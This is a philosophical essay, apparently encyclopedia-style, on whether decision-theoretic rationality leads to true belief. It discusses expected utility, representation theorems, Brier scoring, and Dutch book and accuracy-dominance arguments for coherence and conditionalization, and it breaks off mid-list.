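# Does rational choice lead to true belief?

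## What would it mean for rational choice to lead to true belief?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Philosophers, economists and statisticians use it to rank the available acts from better to worse, given what a person believes and values. What the person should believe is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. The two fields share much of their mathematics, and several well-known arguments use premises about rational choice to draw conclusions about rational belief. Philosophers disagree about how much these arguments show, and in particular about whether choosing well leads people to believe what is true.

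A gambler betting on independent tosses of a fair coin thinks that after three tails in a row, heads is 70 percent likely. At that point she will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and up to 30 cents for one that pays a dollar on tails. She prefers more money to less, and if she prefers one bet to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third. Her choices are perfectly consistent, but whenever she pays 60 cents for a heads ticket she loses 10 cents on average, because the ticket is worth only 50 cents.

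Her mistake is in the 70 percent figure, and it is hard to see how choosing better would correct it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes the question of how to act in light of one's beliefs from the question of what to believe, and the gambler does well on the first and badly on the second. Whether doing well on the first could lead her to do well on the second depends on what "rational" and "lead to" mean here.

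### Credences, utilities and choices

The gambler's 70 percent is a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A *utility* is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and it need not have anything to do with money or self-interest. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. If act A leads to outcomes O₁ to Oₙ in the possible states of the world S₁ to Sₙ, then

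EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ)

where Cr stands for credence and U for utility. Suppose the gambler values each cent equally. A 60-cent ticket on heads gains her 40 cents or loses her 60, so by her lights its expected utility is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60, a gain of 10 cents. She should buy it. With the correct credence of 0.5 the same sum gives a loss of 10 cents.

A rational agent need not act as if what they think most likely is true. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a wild mushroom that is either a tasty paddy straw (credence 0.8) or a lethal death cap (0.2). If a good meal has utility 1, hunger −1 and death −100, then eating the mushroom has an expected utility of −19.2, and going hungry has −1. A sensible forager therefore leaves the mushroom alone while believing that it is probably delicious.

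An agent has *decision-theoretic rationality* if its preferences fit expected utility maximization for some credences and utilities. This is a weak condition because it does not require particular credences, so the gambler meets it.

The credences must still be *coherent*, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability. A logical truth gets 1, a contradiction gets 0, and the credence that one of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. The gambler's credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.3 in tails are coherent, but they would not be if her credence in tails were 0.5 instead.

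There is also a standard rule for changing credences over time, called *conditionalization*. Under this rule, an agent who learns some evidence E sets her new credence in any claim X to her old credence in X and E together, divided by her old credence in E. The gambler can follow this rule exactly. Suppose that before play began she gave credence 0.10 to the first three tosses all landing tails, and 0.07 to three tails followed by heads. After seeing three tails, she divides 0.07 by 0.10 and arrives at a credence of 0.7 that the next toss will land heads. Someone who knew the coin was fair would have started with 0.125 and 0.0625, and arrived at 0.5. Coherence and conditionalization constrain how credences fit together, at a time and across times, but an agent can satisfy both with mistaken starting credences.

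Decision theorists also disagree about how the weights in the expected utility formula should depend on the act. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. An agent faces a transparent box holding £1,000 and an opaque blue box, and may take both or only the blue one. Last night a predictor with an excellent record put £1,000,000 in the blue box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. The agent is 95 percent confident that the prediction is right.

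Under *evidential decision theory*, the value of an act depends on what it would be evidence for. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates that taking the blue box alone has an expected utility of 950,000 and taking both boxes has 51,000, so the agent should leave the £1,000 behind. Under *causal decision theory*, the value of an act depends on what it would cause. The agent cannot now change what is in the blue box, so taking both boxes brings £1,000 more whatever the blue box holds, and the agent should take both. Supporters of the two theories can agree on every fact of the case and every credence in it and still recommend different acts. An argument from rational choice to true belief may therefore depend on which theory of rational choice it starts from.

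### What "truth-conducive" can mean

Epistemologists call a way of forming beliefs *truth-conducive* if it tends to produce true ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes such a process as one that yields mostly true beliefs, or a high ratio of true to false. That is roughly right, but the term can cover claims of quite different strength.

On the most ambitious reading, following the norms of rational choice would guarantee that you believe only truths. This asks too much, since the norms do not guarantee success even in action. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* opens with ten miners trapped together in one of two shafts as water rises, with enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. If the shafts are equally likely and the aim is to save lives,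 the rational choice is to block neither, because the expected deaths are one rather than five, even though this is certain not to be the best act. A theory that recommends such an act under uncertainty is unlikely to guarantee only true beliefs.

A weaker and more plausible claim is that following the norms tends to lead to true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) says that a reliable process can produce some false beliefs, but that the share of true ones must presumably be well above 50 percent. It also notes that "reliable" may refer only to how often a process succeeds in the actual world, or also to how it would do in other possible worlds. The difference matters because a method can work in one setting and fail in another. The entry discusses an imaginary world in which a demon gives everyone perceptions just like ours, all of them false.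 People there trust their eyes as we do and are wrong about nearly everything they see. Whether a method tends to lead to true beliefs therefore depends on its surroundings as well as on the method itself, and anyone who claims that rational choice does so should explain in what surroundings.

Another claim is that a method tends towards truth *by the agent's own lights*, meaning that the agent, given her present credences, expects following it to bring her beliefs close to the truth. This is much easier to establish, because it takes those credences for granted, but it is easily mistaken for the claim that the method actually tends towards truth. The demon's victims expect their eyes to be reliable. The gambler likewise expects her opinions about coins to be accurate, and we can calculate exactly how accurate she expects them to be.

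### Scoring a forecast

To do that, one needs a way of grading credences. A credence of 0.7 in rain is neither true nor false, but it can be more or less accurate. Its *accuracy* is its closeness to the truth value, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The best-known measure of accuracy comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to grade forecasters in a way that would not encourage "hedging", which is forecasting something other than what one thinks will happen in order to get a better grade.

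The *Brier score* is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the corresponding truth value, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster says 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain. If it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it stays dry, the score is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. A series of forecasts is scored by the average, which ranges from 0 for certainty about the right outcomes to 2 for certainty about the wrong ones. Brier presented ten actual forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. They averaged 0.19. Saying 0.3 for rain every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster did better by telling wet periods from dry ones.

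Why square the gap? Consider a forecaster who really has credence 0.7 in rain and wonders which number, x, to announce. She expects a score of

0.7 × 2(1 − x)² + 0.3 × 2x² = 0.42 + 2(x − 0.7)²

and this is lowest when x is exactly 0.7. Announcing 1 would raise her expected score to 0.60, and announcing a cautious 0.5 would raise it to 0.50. Honesty is her best policy. If the score used the plain gap in place of its square, she would expect 1.4 − 0.8x, and could do best by announcing 1 and pretending to be certain.

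Measures that behave as Brier's does are *strictly proper*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) defines a measure as strictly proper if every coherent credence function, meaning every complete assignment of coherent credences, has a better expected score than any alternative when the expectation is calculated using its own credences. The entry treats such measures as measures of *epistemic utility*, the value of a state of belief as a representation of the world. With such a measure, a philosopher can apply decision theory to belief, replacing acts with states of belief and money with accuracy.

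Strict propriety ensures that anyone with coherent credences expects them to score better than any alternative, so it can't be used to tell whose credences are more accurate. After three tails, the gambler puts 0.7 on heads. By the same calculation as the forecaster's, she expects a Brier score of 0.42 for herself and 0.50 for a companion who puts 0.5 on heads, so she has no reason to swap. But the coin is fair, so over many such tosses she will average 0.58 and the companion 0.50. The companion, using the same measure, would have predicted both averages correctly and has no reason to swap either.

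### Where the link can break

To get from rational choice to true belief, then, an argument has to establish three things:

1. If an agent's preferences are rational, there are credences that explain them. Call these the agent's *as-if credences*, since they explain the choices whether or not the agent really holds them.
2. The as-if credences are credences that the agent ought to hold, given the evidence.
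3. Credences that an agent ought to hold are close to the truth, or tend to be.

Each of these can fail while the others stand.

Representation theorems show that suitably orderly preferences fit expected utility maximization for some credences and utilities. This supports the move from preferences to as-if credences, but orderliness alone may not settle which credences those are. Suppose someone leaves the house without an umbrella. They might give rain a credence of 0.4 and hate getting wet, or give it a credence of 0.6 and find a soaking only a nuisance. With figures from the umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, leaving the umbrella behind maximizes expected utility either way, even though both sets of utilities rank the outcomes in the same order. It would take a longer record of choices to narrow down the credences.

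Even if the as-if credences are clear and the agent really holds them, they may still be terrible. Skipper, in *Unifying Epistemic and Practical Rationality*, borrows the case of Charlie, who has eaten soap many times and found it disgusting every time, but is still sure that the next bar will taste great, so he eats it. Skipper grants that Charlie acts rationally in one sense, since he does what he thinks will turn out best, but is interested in another sense in which he does not, and so defines rational action by the credences it is *rational* for an agent to have. That definition is legitimate, but it can't help with the present question, because it builds in a standard for belief, and deriving that standard from rational choice would then be circular. To learn anything about belief from rational choice, we have to use the weaker sense of "rational", in which Charlie and the gambler both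 qualify.

Credences that the evidence supports can also be wrong. An example may be the gambler who expects heads after a run of tails, which is usually considered a plain error, the gambler's fallacy. In *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, Dorst (2024) argues that one should expect this from a group of Bayesians, people with coherent credences who update by conditionalization, if they start out unsure how a process works and then watch it produce results that are in fact independent. They move towards the truth, but they rule out the hypothesis that results come in streaks faster than the hypothesis that results tend to switch, so most of them end up expecting a switch after a run.

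If Dorst is right, the story so far doesn't settle where the gambler went wrong. She may have watched thousands of tosses in which heads followed three tails half the time, and paid no attention. In that case, like Charlie, she has credences she ought not to hold. Or she may have seen few tosses, started with no idea how the coin behaved, and drawn the conclusion her evidence supported. Then her belief and her choice are both reasonable, but her belief is false.

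These gaps are hard to see in ordinary cases because the facts that decide whether people get what they want, such as whether it is raining or the shop is open, usually become evidence soon afterwards. Inaccurate credences therefore lead to worse outcomes and seldom last. In most such cases, an act is also no evidence about the state of the world that its outcome depends on, so causal and evidential decision theory don't conflict as they do in Newcomb's problem.

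## Does acting as if something is likely show that one believes it?

A long enough record of someone's choices might show what she believes, though a single decision to leave an umbrella at home does not settle what she thinks about rain. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out a method for inferring beliefs from choices in his essay "Truth and Probability", and in 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known result of this kind. Both results are *representation theorems*. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is exactly one coherent credence function, together with a utility function that is unique except for its scale, such that she prefers one act to another whenever its expected utility is higher. These theorems seem to let us infer what people believe from what they prefer.

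### From preferences to numbers

Choices depend on credences and utilities together, so Ramsey needed a way to hold one steady while measuring the other. He began with a proposition whose truth the agent does not care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers a holiday in Rome to a holiday at home, but does not mind whether she gets "Rome if heads, home if tails" or "home if heads, Rome if tails". If she maximizes expected utility, and c is her credence in heads, then

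c × U(Rome) + (1 − c) × U(home) = c × U(home) + (1 − c) × U(Rome)

and since Rome and home differ in utility, c must be 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that his definition of credence presupposes that an agent's credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1. A measurement of this kind therefore can't test whether they do.

We can now use the coin to measure her utilities, and then her credence in other events. If she is indifferent between Paris for certain and a coin toss between Rome and home, then the utility of Paris is halfway between those of Rome and home. If home has utility 0 and Rome has utility 1, Paris has 0.5. If she is also indifferent between Brussels for certain and a coin toss between Paris and home, Brussels has 0.25. Finally, suppose she is indifferent between Brussels for certain and a bet that sends her to Rome if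 a certain horse wins and leaves her at home if it loses. Her credence that the horse will win is then 0.25. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the credence would be the same on any other scale.

Savage started from preferences among acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. His axioms require roughly the following:

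- The agent can compare any two acts, and if she prefers a first to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, it makes no difference to her preference between them what that outcome is. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle*.
- If she prefers one outcome to another, she prefers it in every state she considers possible.
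- If she would rather stake one prize on rain than on the horse, she would rather stake any other prize on rain too.
- She is not indifferent between all outcomes, and the states divide so finely that changing the outcome in any one small piece would not reverse a clear preference.

The axiom about prizes gives an order of likelihood, in which rain ranks above the horse's winning if she would rather stake a prize on rain than on the horse. To turn this order into numbers, one can compare rain with the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses. Suppose she does not mind which sequence she stakes a prize on, and so ranks them as equally likely. If she would rather stake the prize on rain than on any 307 of the sequences, but would rather stake it on any 308 of them than on rain, her credence in rain is about 0.30.

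People often break these axioms. Suppose they must choose between two options in a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The first pays £1 million whatever the ticket. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, £5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and £1 million on the rest. Many people choose the first option. If tickets 12 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the second, even though the change affects both options equally. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, cite experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people consistently violated the sure-thing principle in this way.

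It is also doubtful that rationality always requires agents to satisfy the axioms. Bradley argues in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making* that when evidence is very poor, it is too much to expect rationality to yield one precise credence function. If that is right, an agent may reasonably be unable to compare some acts. Even if an agent satisfies every axiom, it does not follow that she has the credences Savage's theorem assigns to her.

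### Money in the rain

Suppose a woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow and one that pays a dollar if it stays dry. This shows that her credence in rain is 1/2 only if a dollar is worth the same to her in either weather. If she walks home on dry days but needs a taxi on wet ones, money might be worth twice as much to her in the rain. Her credence in rain could then be 1/3, because the rain ticket would be worth 1/3 × 2 to her and the dry ticket 2/3 × 1, which is the same.

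Observing more of her bets would not show what she believes. Suppose her credence in rain is one third, and every prize is worth twice as much to her in the rain. Then every outcome of any bet, rain or dry, contributes two thirds of its ordinary utility. She will rank all acts exactly as would someone who has even credences and values money equally in all weather.

Other credences would work as well as 1/3. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a philosophical paper on what credences measure, gives a general method for finding them. One can start with the credences and utilities from Savage's theorem, switch to any other coherent credences that do not give zero to a state the agent takes seriously, and adjust the utilities in each state to compensate. For example, a credence of 1/100 in rain fits the woman's swaps if money is worth 99 times as much to her when it rains. The paper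 notes that the new credences need not even keep the old order, so without assumptions about what she values, her preferences do not show which of two things she thinks more likely.

Savage proved that only one credence function fits a person's preferences if her utilities are the same in every state, but we can't tell from her preferences among acts whether they are. His axioms do exclude some cases in which utility depends on the state. For example, someone who would rather stake an umbrella on rain than on dry weather, but sun cream on dry weather than on rain, violates the axiom about prizes. The woman with the taxi fares does not violate it, because rain doubles the value of every prize alike. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, found that dropping this axiom leaves a theory in which utility may vary with the state. Karni and Schmeidler,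 in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, obtained non-unique credences once they let utility depend on events, and had to bring in separate economic grounds for singling out one set.

One could sensibly ask the woman how likely she thinks rain is, but doing so means accepting that we can't learn everything about her beliefs from her preferences among bets.

### Other ways of making up one's mind

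Even if we knew that a dollar was worth the same to her in any weather, we would still be assuming that she chooses by expected utility. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that the same preferences also fit "beliefs" that break the probability axioms, if we pair them with another decision rule. Replace each credence x with 9x + 1, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10. The gambler's 0.7 in heads becomes 7.3 and her 0.3 in tails becomes 3.7. These add up to 11, although a certainty gets only 10. The new rule is to multiply the utility of each outcome by the corresponding belief, subtract that utility once, and add up the results. For the gambler's 60-cent ticket on heads this gives

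(7.3 × 40 − 40) + (3.7 × (−60) + 60) = 252 − 162 = 90

which is nine times the expected utility of 10 cents that we calculated earlier. The same is true of every other act, so the two rules rank all acts alike.

This looks like a change of units, and *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* treats it as one. Credences are states of mind, not numbers, so two numerical scales may describe the same state, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit may describe the same temperature. But the paper doesn't treat every rival description this way. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.8 in dry weather, and dislikes risk so much that she squares a credence before using it to weigh a prize. The squares, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1, so she bets exactly like a person who has those coherent credences and maximizes expected utility. Yet she is more confident than not of both rain and dry weather,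 which can't both happen. The paper counts differences like this, and like the one over taxi fares, as real psychological differences.

Zynda concluded that the only real features of belief are those that all the rival descriptions share, such as that the agent thinks dry weather more likely than rain. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this leaves too little, because we could no longer say that she thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, or that she is more confident of it than her neighbour is. They point out that nobody has to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, while choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien might take a moment. The sizes of the gaps between credences presumably help explain this difference. We also couldn't apply the Brier score if credences had no sizes.

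They also object more generally that a thing can fit a description without being what is described. A cash machine, for example, fits the description of a bank teller who never tires. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, after a blow to the head, acquires the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his old preferences. Holmes is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he prefers to keep her safe and acts accordingly. Since his preferences have not changed, the theorem assigns him the same credences as before the blow.

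This also damages a popular argument that credences ought to be coherent. Its premises are that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms and that anyone whose preferences satisfy them has coherent credences. But it follows only that we ought to choose *as if* we had coherent credences. The philosopher David Christensen tried to repair the argument by adding the norm that someone who is more confident of one thing than of another ought to prefer staking a prize on the first. As Meacham and Weisberg observe, someone with incoherent credences can also satisfy this norm, provided those credences rank things in the same order as coherent ones. The woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.8 satisfies it, since she is more confident of dry weather and would rather bet on it.

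The difference between acting as if something is likely and believing it also matters in physics and in puzzles about memory loss. Emily Adlam has used it to argue against attempts to base quantum probabilities on rules for betting. In the memory-loss puzzles, good betting odds can differ from a person's credences.

### If belief is whatever guides action

All these objections assume that people have beliefs besides their dispositions to choose. A *behaviourist* about belief denies this. On this view, having a credence of 1/2 in rain is just being disposed to choose as Savage's theorem describes, so the theorem leaves out no further fact about belief. Ramsey moved partway towards this view in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note of 1929. He gave up his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize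 expected utility.

This may satisfy an economist who only wants to predict what people will buy, but it has strange results as an account of belief. Suppose the woman with the taxi fares has watched the weather for years, says that it rains on one day in three, and is right. If she forecasts 1/3 every day, her Brier score will average about 0.44. If her credence is 1/2 by definition, we have to grade her at 0.50, and she does worse only because she pays for taxis. Meacham and Weisberg call this sort of redefinition a "hollow victory". We can define "degree of belief" however we like, but we then need a reason to think the new definition matches what people meant when they asked what she believes.

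*Functionalists* have a more plausible view. They identify a belief by its typical role, which includes responding to evidence and combining with desires to produce action. The American philosopher David Lewis developed this view in detail, and Elliott (2021) explains and largely defends it in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*. Lewis thought that decision theory, without its frills, was "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". If he was right, a functionalist who uses decision theory to interpret people is using "belief" in its ordinary sense.

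Functionalism also deals better with odd cases. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. A strict behaviourist has to say that they think cockroaches are dangerous, or that they have an unusual desire not to touch them. Lewis could say that they do believe cockroaches are harmless but that something is interfering with the belief's usual effects, because he defines a belief by its role in typical agents. He could say something similar about Holmes, whose new beliefs would normally lead to very different behaviour.

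But Lewis did not think that a person's choices settle what they believe, even when combined with everything they ever see or hear. Elliott illustrates his argument with an agent named Karl and three possible worlds in which Karl senses and does exactly the same things throughout his life. On one interpretation, Karl gives these worlds credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and values them at 3, 6 and 9. On another, his credences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and his values are 7, 7 and 5. Either way, the three worlds together have a credence of 0.6 and an average value of 7, so Karl would make the same choices, whatever evidence he received. Yet he considers the third world the most likely of the three on the first interpretation and rules it out on the second.

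Savage's theorem does not remove the problem. Elliott argues that Savage and Lewis mean different things by "choice". Savage's agent ranks every assignment of outcomes to states, including many that nobody could bring about. Lewis's agent, Karl, chooses only among ways he might behave, and what he does shows at most his favorite among the options he believes he has.

Lewis's solution was a principle of *charity*. When several interpretations fit equally well, we should prefer one that makes the person's attitudes reasonable for someone who has lived their life. If the woman with the tickets lives where one day in three is wet and takes a taxi on every wet day, it is more charitable to attribute to her a credence of 1/3 and a greater need for money in the rain. If half the days are wet and she lives above her office, a credence of 1/2 makes better sense of her.

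I think this closes much of the gap that behaviourism only defines away, but it does so by using more than her choices.

Her preferences are the same in both cases. Only a judgement about what it would be reasonable for her to believe separates them. An argument from rational choice to reasonable belief can't rely on that judgement, for the same reason it can't start from Skipper's definition of rational action.

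Acting as if rain is likely can still be good evidence that someone believes it is. We usually know roughly what people want and how much they want it, and few people value money 99 times as much when it rains. A person's bets, conversation and visible surprise tend to support the same conclusion about what they believe, and together they can leave little doubt.

The gambler from the coin game is an easy case because her words and reactions match her bet. After three tails, she bets on heads, tells her companion that heads is due, and is surprised when a fourth tail comes up. Behaviourists and functionalists can agree that her credence in heads was 0.7. Her preferences can also satisfy all of Savage's axioms, even though the coin is fair.

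## Does avoiding sure losses bring beliefs closer to the truth?

The gambler is wrong about the coin, but her credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.3 in tails are coherent. A man's credences are incoherent if he has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will stay dry. Suppose he will therefore pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells him both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so he gets a dollar back and loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

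His beliefs are also less accurate than they could have been, whatever the weather. If it rains, his Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.52, and if it stays dry the two terms swap and the total is the same. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5 he would do slightly better, scoring 0.50 either way, and he can work this out without knowing whether it will rain.

Each of these facts is a premise in an argument that credences ought to be coherent. Both arguments apply the same rule of rational choice, which is to avoid an option if some alternative is certain to turn out better.

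### The Dutch book theorem

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss. Ramsey mentioned in passing in 1926 that a cunning bettor could make one against anybody who broke the laws of probability. A bet's *betting quotient* is its price divided by its prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the theorem that if someone's betting quotients violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those quotients is a Dutch book.

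For each axiom, the proof shows how to construct a sure loss for someone who violates it. Suppose a winning ticket pays a dollar, and a racegoer will buy or sell tickets on the red horse at 30 cents, on the blue horse at 30 cents, and on "red or blue" at 70 cents. The third price ought to be the sum of the other two. The bookmaker sells him the "red or blue" ticket for 70 cents and buys the two single tickets from him for 60 cents in total. The racegoer then loses 10 cents whatever happens, because if either horse wins, he collects a dollar on the "red or blue" ticket and owes a dollar on the winning horse's ticket, and if neither wins, no ticket pays.

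John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets at quotients obeying the axioms guarantees a loss. By the bettor's own quotients, each bet has an expected value of zero, and so does any finite set of them. A set that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value. The argument for coherence needs this result, because becoming coherent would have little point if coherent people were just as exposed to sure losses.

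### Is losing money the wrong kind of reason?

The prospect of losing 20 cents gives the man a reason to be careful about betting, but it is less clear that it gives him a reason to change his mind about the weather. He could refuse to bet, and few bookmakers know his credences anyway. If he is as willing to sell tickets at 60 cents as to buy them, a careless bookmaker might buy both from him, and he would gain 20 cents for certain. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". Hájek repairs the argument by supposing that people accept any bet that looks fair *or better*. Coherent people can then also profit for certain from careless bookmakers, but only incoherent people can suffer sure losses.

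Even so, the complaint is about money. Suppose a millionaire pays $1,000 to anyone whose credences in rain and dry weather add up to 1.2. The man would then profit by keeping his credences, but the prize is no evidence about the weather, though a gain in accuracy would be harder to dismiss. For this sort of reason, James Joyce called the Dutch book argument unsuitable as an "epistemic" justification of coherence in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998).

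The safest price and the most reasonable belief also seem to differ in some cases. Suppose someone has to quote a price for a bet on a mathematical claim that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, and she has no idea which. Coherence requires a credence of 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so any price in between exposes her to a sure loss. She would avoid the loss by guessing correctly, but a credence of 1/2 seems to reflect her evidence much better.

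### What if the bets only reveal a fault?

Defenders of the argument usually reply that the money is a way to show an inconsistency. Ramsey wrote that if someone broke the laws of probability, his choices would depend on the form in which the options were offered. The man with the tickets, for example, values a guaranteed dollar at $1 when the bookmaker describes it that way, and at $1.20 when the bookmaker describes it as a pair of tickets.

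On this reading, though, the inconsistency is in what the bettor is willing to pay. Christensen argues in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) that the fault is in the beliefs themselves. He imagines agents who have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If one of them were more confident that it would rain than that it would rain or snow, its beliefs would surely be flawed, and it would be strained to explain the flaw by the bad bets the agent would make if it acquired preferences.

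Christensen proposes instead that credences *sanction* bets as fair. Other things being equal, a credence of 2/3 justifies regarding a bet at two to one as fair, even for someone who dislikes risk and would never take it. If a single set of beliefs sanctions odds that a bookmaker could exploit by reasoning alone, something is wrong with the odds, and therefore with the beliefs that sanction them. Christensen offers this as intuitive support for coherence, not as conclusive proof.

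The weak point is the step from credences to fair prices. The philosopher Brian Hedden noticed that it assumes part of what the argument is meant to establish, and the man's own figures show how. With the expected utility formula and his actual credences, a 60-cent ticket on rain is worth

0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12 cents

so he should turn it down. The price at which he expects to break even is 50 cents, for either ticket, and if he buys both at that price he loses nothing. To make him pay 60 cents, we have to weight his possible loss by 0.4. But 0.4 is what his credence in dry weather would be if he were already coherent.

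Incoherent credences therefore need not lead to sure losses; whether they do depends on how a person turns them into prices. Alexander Pruss developed a more general pricing rule under which people with certain kinds of incoherent credences avoid every Dutch book. Christensen later acknowledged, in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001), that Dutch book arguments depend on connecting beliefs to preferences, and that preferences are not clearly an epistemic matter.

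### Losing accuracy for certain

At 50 cents a ticket the man's money is safe, but he still has a Brier score of 0.52 when he could have had 0.50. Joyce's argument for coherence relies on this kind of inaccuracy instead of bets. One set of credences *dominates* another if it is more accurate in every possible state of the world. Joyce proved that, given certain conditions on how to measure inaccuracy, every incoherent set of credences is dominated by some coherent set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* singles out one of these conditions, convexity. It requires, roughly, that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate than either.

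Later work replaced Joyce's conditions with simpler ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic utility gives the strongest version. Suppose the agent has opinions about finitely many propositions, and that the measure of accuracy is strictly proper and continuous, so that tiny changes in credence never make the score jump. Then:

1. For every incoherent credence function, there is a coherent one that is more accurate in every state of the world.
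2. For a coherent credence function, there is no alternative that is at least as accurate in every state and more accurate in some.

The second part is needed for the same reason as the converse theorem for Dutch books. If coherent credences could also be dominated, the man would gain nothing by adopting them.

For the Brier score and only two propositions, a drawing of a square shows why this is true. One side represents the credence in rain and the other the credence in dry weather. The truth is either the corner (1, 0) or the corner (0, 1), and the Brier score is the squared distance from a person's credences to the true corner. The coherent credences lie on the straight line between those corners. The man's credences are off the line at (0.6, 0.6), and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras, his squared distance to either corner is 0.52, the sum of the squared distance from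 (0.5, 0.5) to that corner, 0.50, and the squared distance from his credences to (0.5, 0.5), 0.02. Anyone off the line can get closer to both corners by moving straight towards it, while someone already on the line can get closer to one corner only by moving away from the other.

The answer depends heavily on how we measure inaccuracy. If we score the man by the plain gap between credence and truth value instead of its square, he gets 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whatever the weather. Credences of 0.5 each also get 1, and no credences do better in both cases. Joyce later defended strict propriety by arguing that any coherent credences could be the only rational response to some body of evidence. If, on some measure, a person with those credences expected others to be equally accurate, they could reasonably switch without learning anything new, so the original credences would not be the only rational response.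 Hájek has criticized this argument.

Ben Levinstein also points out that the importance of a proposition can depend on how the world turns out. Accuracy about a particular person's well-being might matter a great deal to you if you fall in love with them, and hardly at all if you never meet. When importance varies in this way, the overall measure is no longer strictly proper, and the argument from dominance fails.

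Even if we accept the Brier score, coherent credences can be further from the truth than incoherent ones. Suppose the man has a sister who is 0.99 confident of rain and 0.01 confident of dry weather. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from her at her own odds, and no other credences dominate hers. Yet if tomorrow is dry, she scores 0.99² + 0.99², or about 1.96 out of a worst possible 2, while her incoherent brother scores 0.52.

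This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that *some* coherent credences score better than his whether or not it rains. Her credences would have scored 0.0002 if it had rained. Over many such days, her average score would be better than his only if it rained on more than about 73 percent of them.

The coherent credences that dominate the man's are also only slightly more accurate than his. They give rain between about 0.49 and 0.51. If it rains on nine out of ten days like tomorrow, moving to 0.5 would improve his average score from 0.52 to 0.50. Someone who had read the weather records and gave rain a credence of 0.9 would average 0.18.

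### Plans for changing one's mind

Both kinds of argument also apply to learning. Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of a woman's sight. Her credence that it shows a four is 1/6. If she learns that the number is even, conditionalization would raise her credence to 1/3, but she plans to raise it to 1/2.

A bookmaker who knows her plan can exploit it. He buys a ticket from her for 33⅓ cents that pays a dollar on a four, and agrees to cancel the deal if the number is odd. She thinks this is fair. If the number is even, he sells the ticket back to her for 50 cents, which by then she also thinks is fair, and she has lost 16⅔ cents. To profit from an odd number too, he also makes a side bet with her at the start, for 8⅓ cents, which she wins if the number is even and loses if it is odd. She then loses 8⅓ cents overall whatever the number is. David Lewis devised this argument, and Paul Teller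 first reported it in 1973.

The trap works only because she settled on her plan in advance. If she had moved to 1/2 without planning to, the bookmaker would not have known which bets to set up. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes, the argument shows at most that one should not commit beforehand to a rival rule. Dmitri Gallow has shown that even people who conditionalize can fall into such traps if the things they might learn overlap.

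In 2006 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an argument for conditionalization that replaces money with accuracy. They compared plans, where a plan assigns a set of new credences to each thing one might learn, and judged each plan by the accuracy one expects from it beforehand. Their theorem is that, for any strictly proper measure, the best plan is to conditionalize. For the woman with the die, the expected Brier scores on "four" and "not four" are about

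- 0.22 if she plans to conditionalize;
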